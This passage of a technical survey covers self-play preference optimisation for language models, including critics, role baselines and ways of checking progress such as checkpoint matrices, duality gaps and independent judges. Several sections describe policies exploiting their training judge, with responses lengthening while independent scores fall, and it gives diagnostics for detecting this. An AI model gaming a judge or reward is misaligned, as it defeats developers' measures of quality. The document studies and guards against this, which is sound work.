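One critic read the reference answer as well as the partial response, which made the win probability easier to predict. Xu and colleagues expect such a critic to bias the update because the policy never sees the reference answer. This objection seems too strong when the critic serves only as a baseline, at λ = 1. The policy chooses its next token without seeing the reference answer, so a baseline that depends on that answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

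The other critic read only the prompt and the partial response. To give it a predictable target, Xu and colleagues trained a separate model to score one response at a time. They trained this model so that differences between its scores matched the judge's win probabilities. The critic learned from these scores, while the policy's reward still came from the pairwise judge. This removes the mismatch with the policy, but the critic inherits the scoring model's errors.

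### SPPO's token-level argument

Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO's loss implicitly encourages the policy to learn token-level values, which would give the policy some of a critic's benefits without a second network. They build on *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), which treats each token as a separate action and makes a similar argument for DPO.

The argument assumes that all responses have the same number of tokens, that the reference policy is π_t, the policy at the start of the round, and that the only reward is the win rate against π_t, which arrives after the last token. It also assumes the exact normaliser Z_t. Define the soft value of a partial response as

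V*(s) = (1/η) log E[exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))], where π_t continues s to produce y.

If token a extends s to s', the ideal next policy π* satisfies

log(π*(a|s)/π_t(a|s)) = η[V*(s') − V*(s)].

So the change in each token's log-probability is η times the change in soft value. Before the first token, V* equals log Z_t/η. Substituting this into SPPO's loss gives

[Σ log(π(a_h|s_h)/π*(a_h|s_h))]², summed over the tokens of the response.

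If this loss is zero for every response that π_t can produce, π and π* assign the same probability to every complete response. These probabilities determine the probability of each next token, so the two policies also agree token by token. Wu and colleagues' claim therefore holds at the exact minimiser.

A finite training run guarantees much less, because the loss for one response constrains only the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Suppose a response has two tokens, which change the soft value by +0.1 and −0.3. With η = 10, the correct log-ratios are +1 and −3, but −1 and −1 also add up to −2 and give zero loss. Training can distinguish these solutions only with other responses that share one of the tokens, and SPPO trained on only two selected responses per prompt.

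At the start of a round, SPPO's update also multiplies every token's ∇log π in a response by the same number. Token-level credit can emerge only from averaging over many updates, as with any policy gradient on whole responses.

The practical version also departs from the premises by replacing the normaliser with a constant. At its setting of η = 1,000, even an exact soft value would be a poor guide to how the current policy will finish a response, because it is barely affected by bad continuations. If a partial response leads half the time to a win rate of 0.9 and half the time to 0.1, its ordinary value is 0.5 but its soft value is 0.899.

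Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward. This is true even of an untrained model, so the proof does not show that the implied reward matches the judge's preferences. Their evidence that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens is only qualitative.

### A critic for simulated robots

The algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), is separate from SPPO despite the similar name. In theory, SPO computes an advantage for each action after each possible history. The practical version trains agents on control tasks, such as moving a simulated four-legged robot, and keeps the critic:

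1. The agent produces a trajectory, which is the full sequence of its states and actions.
2. The judge compares it with a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories, and the average result becomes the reward.
3. The program divides this reward equally among the steps.
4. PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), another algorithm with a critic, updates the agent.
5. The new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the queue.

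Swamy and colleagues prove that dividing the reward equally among the steps leaves the best policy unchanged, though this division does not identify the good steps. They found that it made training much faster, but warn that it can make a critic harder to train, because each step's share depends on the whole trajectory while the critic's input is only the current state. A critic for a language model normally takes the whole response so far as input, which removes much of this problem.

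The queue reduces generation because it reuses one set of past trajectories for every new trajectory. This reuse doesn't carry over directly to language models, where each prompt needs its own opponent responses.

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model that they kept updating during training. When the judge always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, SPO matched or beat the reward model. When they flipped some verdicts at random, SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. They suggest that a learned reward model helps by averaging out mistaken verdicts. Both methods used critics of the same size, so a critic alone did not always make up for a noisy reward. The experiments don't show how much the critic helped, because neither method was tested without one.

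### Conversations with many turns

A critic is more useful when the judge gives one verdict on a whole conversation. A question from a chatbot may look unhelpful until the user's reply makes a better answer possible. Lang and colleagues designed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) for this case. The policy has two conversations about the same topic, a preference model compares them, and a critic predicts the value at each turn, rather than at each token as InstructGPT's critic does.

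Their theoretical version updates each turn separately, using the values defined earlier plus a penalty for future divergence from the reference policy. They prove that its last policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game if the values and updates are exact.

In their main experiment, Lang and colleagues used small T5 language models as a teacher and a student in conversations of about ten turns. They trained the teacher with MTPO and compared it with teachers trained in other ways. Some of these learned from comparisons of two replies at a single turn, for which the judge either estimated each reply's effect on the rest of the conversation or was given a sampled continuation of each. A prompted 3-billion-parameter model judged the trained teachers on 1,600 conversations per pair, and the results are averages over three training runs of each method.

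| Teacher compared with MTPO | What the judge compared during training | MTPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | – | 90.9% |
| Nash-MD | Two replies at one turn | 71.9% |
| Nash-MD | Sampled continuations of two replies | 70.2% |
| Conventional RLHF | Two replies at one turn | 60.8% |
| Conventional RLHF | Sampled continuations of two replies | 60.4% |
| Conventional RLHF | Two whole conversations | 56.7% |

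Comparing whole conversations clearly helped, but sampling continuations barely improved on letting the judge guess. Lang and colleagues point out that even an accurate estimate of the current policy's value becomes biased as the policy changes. A critic's estimates become biased in the same way, but MTPO keeps retraining the critic on new conversations.

MTPO beat RLHF on whole conversations, 56.7% to 43.3%. Both methods use the same actor-critic procedure, so the difference comes from the reward. A variant of MTPO that plays against a mixture of its current policy and the reference policy beat plain MTPO 56.1% of the time.

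In a second experiment, the policy played a car dealer trying to sell at the highest price. It scored 58.4 when trained directly on the price. MTPO scored 57.1 with preferences based on the true prices and 58.6 with a learned preference model, while RLHF with a learned reward model scored 53.2. Win probabilities were therefore almost as useful as the price when training included a critic. But Lang and colleagues did not run MTPO without its critic, and they caution that their models were small and their environments simulated.

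### A separate baseline for each role

Some self-play games need a better baseline than a constant one half, but one much simpler than a learned critic. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One model plays both sides, but the sides may have different chances of winning. In noughts and crosses, for example, moving first is an advantage.

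Their method, role-conditioned advantage estimation, keeps a moving average b of the results for each game and role. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. After a game with result R, the program updates

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

and uses R − b as the advantage for every turn that this player took. Since the program updates b first, the advantage equals α times the difference between R and the old average. The dependence on R only scales the update by a constant, as the leave-one-out baseline does in a round robin.

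Suppose the first player wins 60% of games, draws 10% and loses 30%. The baselines settle near +0.3 for the first player and −0.3 for the second. A win then has an advantage of about 0.7 for the first player and about 1.3 for the second, because a win is less expected from the weaker side.

When Liu and colleagues removed these baselines, the model's reasoning before its moves shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra variance in the gradient without baselines. That may not be the whole explanation, because in the 60-10-30 example the baselines lower the mean squared advantage by only 10%, from 0.90 to 0.81. Repeated runs would help to rule out chance.

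The same idea can correct a judge's position bias without calling the judge twice. If responses shown first win 60% of their comparisons, developers can subtract 0.6 from the result of each response shown first and 0.4 from the result of each response shown second. This removes a constant position bonus as long as the program assigns positions at random.

Role baselines don't distinguish good turns from bad ones within a game. Every turn by the same player gets the same advantage, so if a player opens well and then loses by a blunder, the update makes the good opening less likely too.

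### Deciding whether to train one

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare training the same language model on the same pairwise reward with and without a critic. Xu and colleagues report that their pairwise method beats standard PPO, but both methods train a critic. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) includes runs with PPO and A2C, which use critics, and with GRPO, which doesn't, but its experiments test ways of shaping the reward, not whether a critic helps.

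*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives indirect evidence that critics can contain useful information. It used a frozen, pretrained critic as the reward for training on mathematics. The policy trained this way, without any labels, averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO trained with access to the correct answers and 40.0% before training. The differences are small, and the correctness of a mathematical answer doesn't depend on an opponent. A frozen critic would be less suitable for self-play, where the correct prediction changes with the policy.

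Developers who haven't tested a critic directly can start from how much compute it adds. If generating, judging and training on a response takes c units of compute and the critic adds k, the critic is worthwhile only if it reduces the variance of the gradient by more than a fraction k/(c + k). Otherwise, using the same compute for more prompts would reduce the noise further.

Suppose generating and training on a response takes one unit of compute, the critic adds another, and the judge is called once per response. A small preference model that takes 0.2 units per call gives a threshold of 1/2.2, or 45%. A reasoning judge that takes five units lowers it to 1/7, or 14%. That is still above the 9% limit for λ = 1 in the earlier example, so even with the reasoning judge, the critic would need a lower λ and predictions accurate enough to keep the bias small.

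| Task | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|
| Short responses, judging takes little compute | Baseline of one half, more prompts |
| Long single responses, judging takes little compute | Baseline of one half, more prompts |
| Long single responses, judging takes a lot of compute | Test a critic that predicts values after sentences or paragraphs |
| Games with unequal roles and few turns | Moving average for each game and role |
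| Many turns, one verdict at the end | Test a critic that predicts one value per turn |

A learned critic is most worth training when a conversation has many turns and each verdict takes a lot of compute. Response length alone is a weaker reason, because a critic could save more on longer responses but each token's effect is harder to predict. If judging finished responses is the only bottleneck, a pointwise win-rate model can reduce judge calls without predicting the value of partial responses.

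Developers can test a critic before letting it affect the policy. They can train it on responses from a critic-free run, then compare its predictions at several points in responses to held-out prompts with the eventual votes. If it predicts the votes no better halfway through a response than at the start, it has not learned anything useful for assigning credit. If it does predict them better, a short run against a critic-free baseline with equal total compute can show whether the improvement justifies the extra compute the critic uses.

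## Checking that training makes progress

In self-play, the average reward stays at one half throughout training because the opponent changes along with the policy. The reward curve is therefore flat whether the responses get better or worse. If the logged reward includes the KL penalty, the curve falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy, even when the responses are getting better.

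The win rate against a fixed opponent rises as the policy improves, but it soon flattens as it approaches 100%. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds and each stage of training adds 1 to the score of every response. The win rate over the reference policy then goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Developers can instead plot the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. The log-odds rise by 1 at every stage, but the estimate becomes noisier. With 1,000 votes, its standard error is 0.06 at a win rate of 50% and 0.24 at 98%.

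### Held-out opponents and earlier checkpoints

Developers can get a better curve by measuring the policy's win rate against several fixed opponents on prompts not used in training. The reference policy, a few earlier checkpoints and one or two unrelated models of similar strength are enough to start with. When the policy beats one of these opponents more than about 90% of the time, developers should add a stronger one and keep both for a while so that the two curves overlap.

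Checkpoints saved close together may differ too little to measure. Near an even contest, the standard error from n votes is 0.5/√n, so separating a 52% win rate from 50% by two standard errors takes 2,500 votes. Comparing the policy with a checkpoint from much earlier in the run gives a larger difference for the same number of votes.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) trained models with six methods for ten epochs each, which produced 60 checkpoints and 1,770 possible pairings. To save judge calls, it measured every checkpoint against the reference policy, kept the best two from each method and compared those 12 with each other in at most 66 pairings. After one epoch, the six methods' win rates over the reference policy ranged from 53.3% to 62.5%, so the reference policy was still a useful opponent. The shortcut assumes that a checkpoint that does well against the reference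 policy also does well against other checkpoints, which fails when policies beat each other in a cycle.

### A matrix of checkpoints

Suppose developers compare three checkpoints with each other and with the reference policy, using 2,000 votes per pair. Each entry is the row model's win rate over the column model:

| | Reference policy | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
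| Checkpoint 1 | 70% | 50% | 42% | 57% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 74% | 58% | 50% | 41% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 76% | 43% | 59% | 50% |

The win rate over the reference policy rises at every checkpoint, and each checkpoint beats the one before it. But checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 1 only 43% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds from the two consecutive matchups would multiply (1.38 × 1.44 = 1.99), and checkpoint 3 would win about 67% of the time. The standard error of each win rate is about 1.1 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

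Each checkpoint here loses to another more than half the time, but a mixture of all three avoids this. If developers draw 37.5% of responses from checkpoint 1, 29.2% from checkpoint 2 and 33.3% from checkpoint 3, each checkpoint beats the mixture exactly half the time. The mixture beats the reference policy 73% of the time. Developers can find the weights for larger matrices with linear programming. Hosseini and colleagues apply the same calculation to sampled responses in their Best-of-Nash algorithm.

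A full matrix of ten checkpoints has 45 pairs. Judging each pair on 1,000 prompts in both orders takes 90,000 judge calls, about as many as six of the round-robin updates described in the section on judge calls.

The matrix in the SPPO paper contains no such cycle. Wu and colleagues used PairRM, the training judge, to compare models from three rounds of SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO. With all three methods, newer models beat older ones. This is weak evidence that cycling is rare, because there were only three rounds and responses grew longer in every round. A judge biased towards length would pick the newer model each time, which could hide a cycle in other qualities people care about.

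Other papers try to prove that training won't cycle. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) claims that its last policy converges to the equilibrium of the original game, whose objective has no KL penalty. It still uses a KL penalty within each stage of training, but according to *RSPO*, it periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) also drops the KL terms from the game, and says that its last policy may not converge as a result.

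*RSPO* keeps the penalty and proves that the last policy approaches the equilibrium of the regularised game:

KL(π*, π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 + ητ)^(−t) KL(π*, μ), provided that η ≤ τ.

With η = τ = 0.1, the bound takes 70 rounds to halve, but the paper's main comparisons lasted three rounds. This literature seems to have no direct measurements of cycling in language models, so developers have to look for it in their own runs.

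### The duality gap

A matrix can only reveal opponents that developers already have. The duality gap covers every possible opponent. By antisymmetry, the opponent that beats the policy most often is also the one the policy beats least often, so the gap simplifies to

gap(π) = 2 max P(π' ≻ π) − 1, with the maximum taken over all policies π'.

In the earlier cycle, the policy that answers with A 60% of the time loses most often to an opponent that always answers with C, which wins 56.7% of the time. The policy's gap is 0.133. This calculation is exact because there are only three responses.

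Developers can't search every possible opponent policy for a language model, so any opponent they try gives only a lower bound on the gap. In the checkpoint matrix, checkpoint 1 beats checkpoint 3 57% of the time, so checkpoint 3 has a gap of at least 0.14. To tighten the bound, developers can freeze the policy and train a new model only to beat it. If the new model wins 65% of the time, the gap is at least 0.30. If it wins half the time, the policy may be near equilibrium, or the new model may have trained badly.

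Noise can also inflate the bound. Suppose 20 opponents are all exactly as good as the policy, and each plays 500 independent contests against it. The luckiest will win about 54% of its contests on average, which suggests a gap of 0.08 when the true gap is zero. Developers should retest the best opponent on fresh prompts before they trust the figure, and do the same when they pick the best of many checkpoints.

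Even an exact gap would be exact only for the judge used to measure it. Hosseini and colleagues prove that a judge's errors limit how small the gap for true preferences can be guaranteed to be. In their construction, the judge slightly favours one response over all the others, and its verdicts are the same whether people agree or narrowly prefer a second response. With ten equally likely responses and a typical judge error of 0.04, any algorithm that relies on this judge can end up with a true gap of at least 0.14.

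In their main experiments, Hosseini and colleagues report win rates over reference answers instead of the gap. On UltraFeedback prompts, the untrained policy won 23.9% of the time and Best-of-Nash won 48.8%. Under the judge that scored these comparisons, the gap was therefore at least 0.52 for the untrained policy and at least 0.02 for Best-of-Nash. On a summarisation dataset, Best-of-Nash won 73.5% of the time, but this gives no useful bound on its gap because the reference answers lost more often than they won. Each dataset contributed only 100 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

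### An independent judge

If the policy has learned to exploit the training judge, every check that uses this judge will show progress. One example is the iterative IPO run from Wu and colleagues, which overtook SPPO under PairRM only in the third round. The same IPO models gave different results on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers.

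| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,676 | 14.72% | 17.11% | 41.93% |
| IPO, round 1 | 1,693 | 20.77% | 23.78% | 43.75% |
| IPO, round 2 | 2,660 | 23.38% | 21.08% | 39.20% |
| IPO, round 3 | 2,760 | 22.47% | 20.06% | 37.45% |

The first round looks like real progress, with higher scores and almost no change in response length. In the second, responses became 57% longer, and both the length-controlled win rate and the mathematics score fell. These warning signs appeared one round before IPO took the lead under PairRM. The raw win rate still rose in the second round, so adding a second judge is not enough if it shares the first one's bias toward longer responses. Tasks with checkable answers help because their scores don't depend on a judge's preferences, but they cover only part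 of what users want.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether PairRM's judgements were still useful on the trained policy's responses. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and used PairRM to choose one. This raised the third SPPO model's length-controlled win rate from 28.53% to 32.13%, and they conclude that SPPO had not over-optimised against PairRM. The result shows that PairRM could still pick better responses from that model's output, but the test can't detect a flaw that all 16 responses share, such as a general increase in length. The gain was 3.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the untrained model.

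### Length and distance from the reference policy

Three rounds can be too few to reveal a decline. *RSPO* repeated SPPO on Mistral-7B for nine rounds, with PairRM as the judge and five responses per prompt:

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.36% | 24.04% | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.38% | 27.43% | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.17% | 29.75% | 2,051 |
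| 4 | 28.45% | 30.20% | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.93% | 30.11% | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.03% | 30.99% | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.46% | 28.25% | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.94% | 28.26% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.47% | 28.57% | 3,402 |

The length-controlled win rate peaked in round 3 and the raw win rate in round 6, while responses grew longer throughout. The small changes between rounds 3 and 6 could be noise, but the later drop of about 6 points is less likely to be. *RSPO* attributes the drop to over-optimisation. Repeated prompts may also have contributed, because the usual setup has only three sets of prompts, one for each of the first three rounds.

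SPPO penalises distance only from the policy at the start of each round, so nothing limits the total distance from the reference policy μ. *RSPO* adds a penalty for that distance, λ R(π, μ), to SPPO's loss.

R can be the usual KL(π, μ), the forward version KL(μ, π), another divergence or a weighted sum of divergences. For the usual KL, the program uses the squared log-ratio, [log(π(y)/μ(y))]², whose average gradient points in the same direction as the KL gradient when the responses come from the current policy.

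The best combination for Mistral used both KL divergences. For the other two base models, the usual KL divergence alone worked best. The results after three rounds were:

| Base model | SPPO, length-controlled win rate | SPPO, length | *RSPO*, length-controlled win rate | *RSPO*, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.53% | 2,163 | 35.44% | 2,286 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.77% | 2,066 | 43.66% | 2,504 |
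| Gemma-2-2B | 50.54% | 2,471 | 51.83% | 2,443 |

The *RSPO* version of Mistral also beat the SPPO version 57% to 43% when judged by PairRM, the training judge, so the improvement showed up on both PairRM and AlpacaEval. Over a longer run, the version with the usual KL penalty avoided much of SPPO's decline.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Reducing the weight on the forward KL term from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the Mistral result from 35.44% to 32.24%, so some of the lead depends on tuning. The penalty also looks very weak. Differentiating the loss shows that λ acts like a KL coefficient of λ/η in the reward. With λ = 0.5 and SPPO's default η of 1,000, the coefficient is 0.0005, so even a log-ratio of 50 lowers the reward by only 0.025. Repeated runs would show how much of a 7-point gain this term can produce.

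Penalizing distance from μ doesn't necessarily control response length. The Llama model trained with *RSPO* wrote responses 21% longer than the SPPO model's, and in the Mistral experiments a stronger penalty on the usual KL divergence made responses longer. Developers should therefore track distance and length separately. The average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over the policy's own responses estimates KL(π, μ) and needs no judge calls. This log ratio is a sum over tokens, so doubling a response's length can double it even if the policy chooses each token the same way. Dividing by the number of tokens separates the effect of length from changes in how the policy chooses tokens.

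### Groups with almost no spread

When the win rates within a group are nearly equal, the group provides almost no useful training signal. If the judge returns probabilities, developers can easily track the share of such groups, for instance by counting the groups of eight whose win rates have a standard deviation below 0.02. If the judge instead gives a single vote per comparison in a round robin of eight, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 0.19, so developers should compare the spread with that value instead of zero.

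A rising share in self-play means the judge barely distinguishes between the responses, often because the policy has started to repeat itself. *RSPO* measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which is higher when responses have more wording in common. Over three rounds, Self-BLEU rose slightly with SPPO, from 0.751 to 0.758, and fell from 0.747 to 0.714 with the combined penalty.

The usual cause with a fixed opponent is that it has become too weak. At a 99% win rate, for example, all eight votes are wins in about 92% of groups.

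A large spread can still be pure noise. Judging each response against separate opponents, as described earlier, can detect this. For the policy with good and weak responses, advantages from two sets of five votes would have a correlation of about 0.33. If the correlation is close to zero, the spread comes from chance and the updates push the policy in random directions.

| What developers see | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
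|---|---|---|
| A new checkpoint beats the last one but loses to an older one | Cycling | Repeat the lost comparison on fresh prompts with another judge |
| The training judge reports gains, other measures fall and responses grow longer | Exploitation of the judge | Compare only responses of similar length |
| The policy wins nearly every training contest and most groups are unanimous | An opponent too weak to teach | Switch to a recent checkpoint and see whether the spread returns |
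| Distance from the reference policy grows, but new checkpoints only tie with old ones | Noise mistaken for signal | Correlate advantages from two separate sets of opponents |

Developers can log length, distance and spread at every update because training already produces the data for them. They can run comparisons with fixed opponents and an independent judge every few hundred updates, and compute a full matrix before choosing which checkpoint to deploy.
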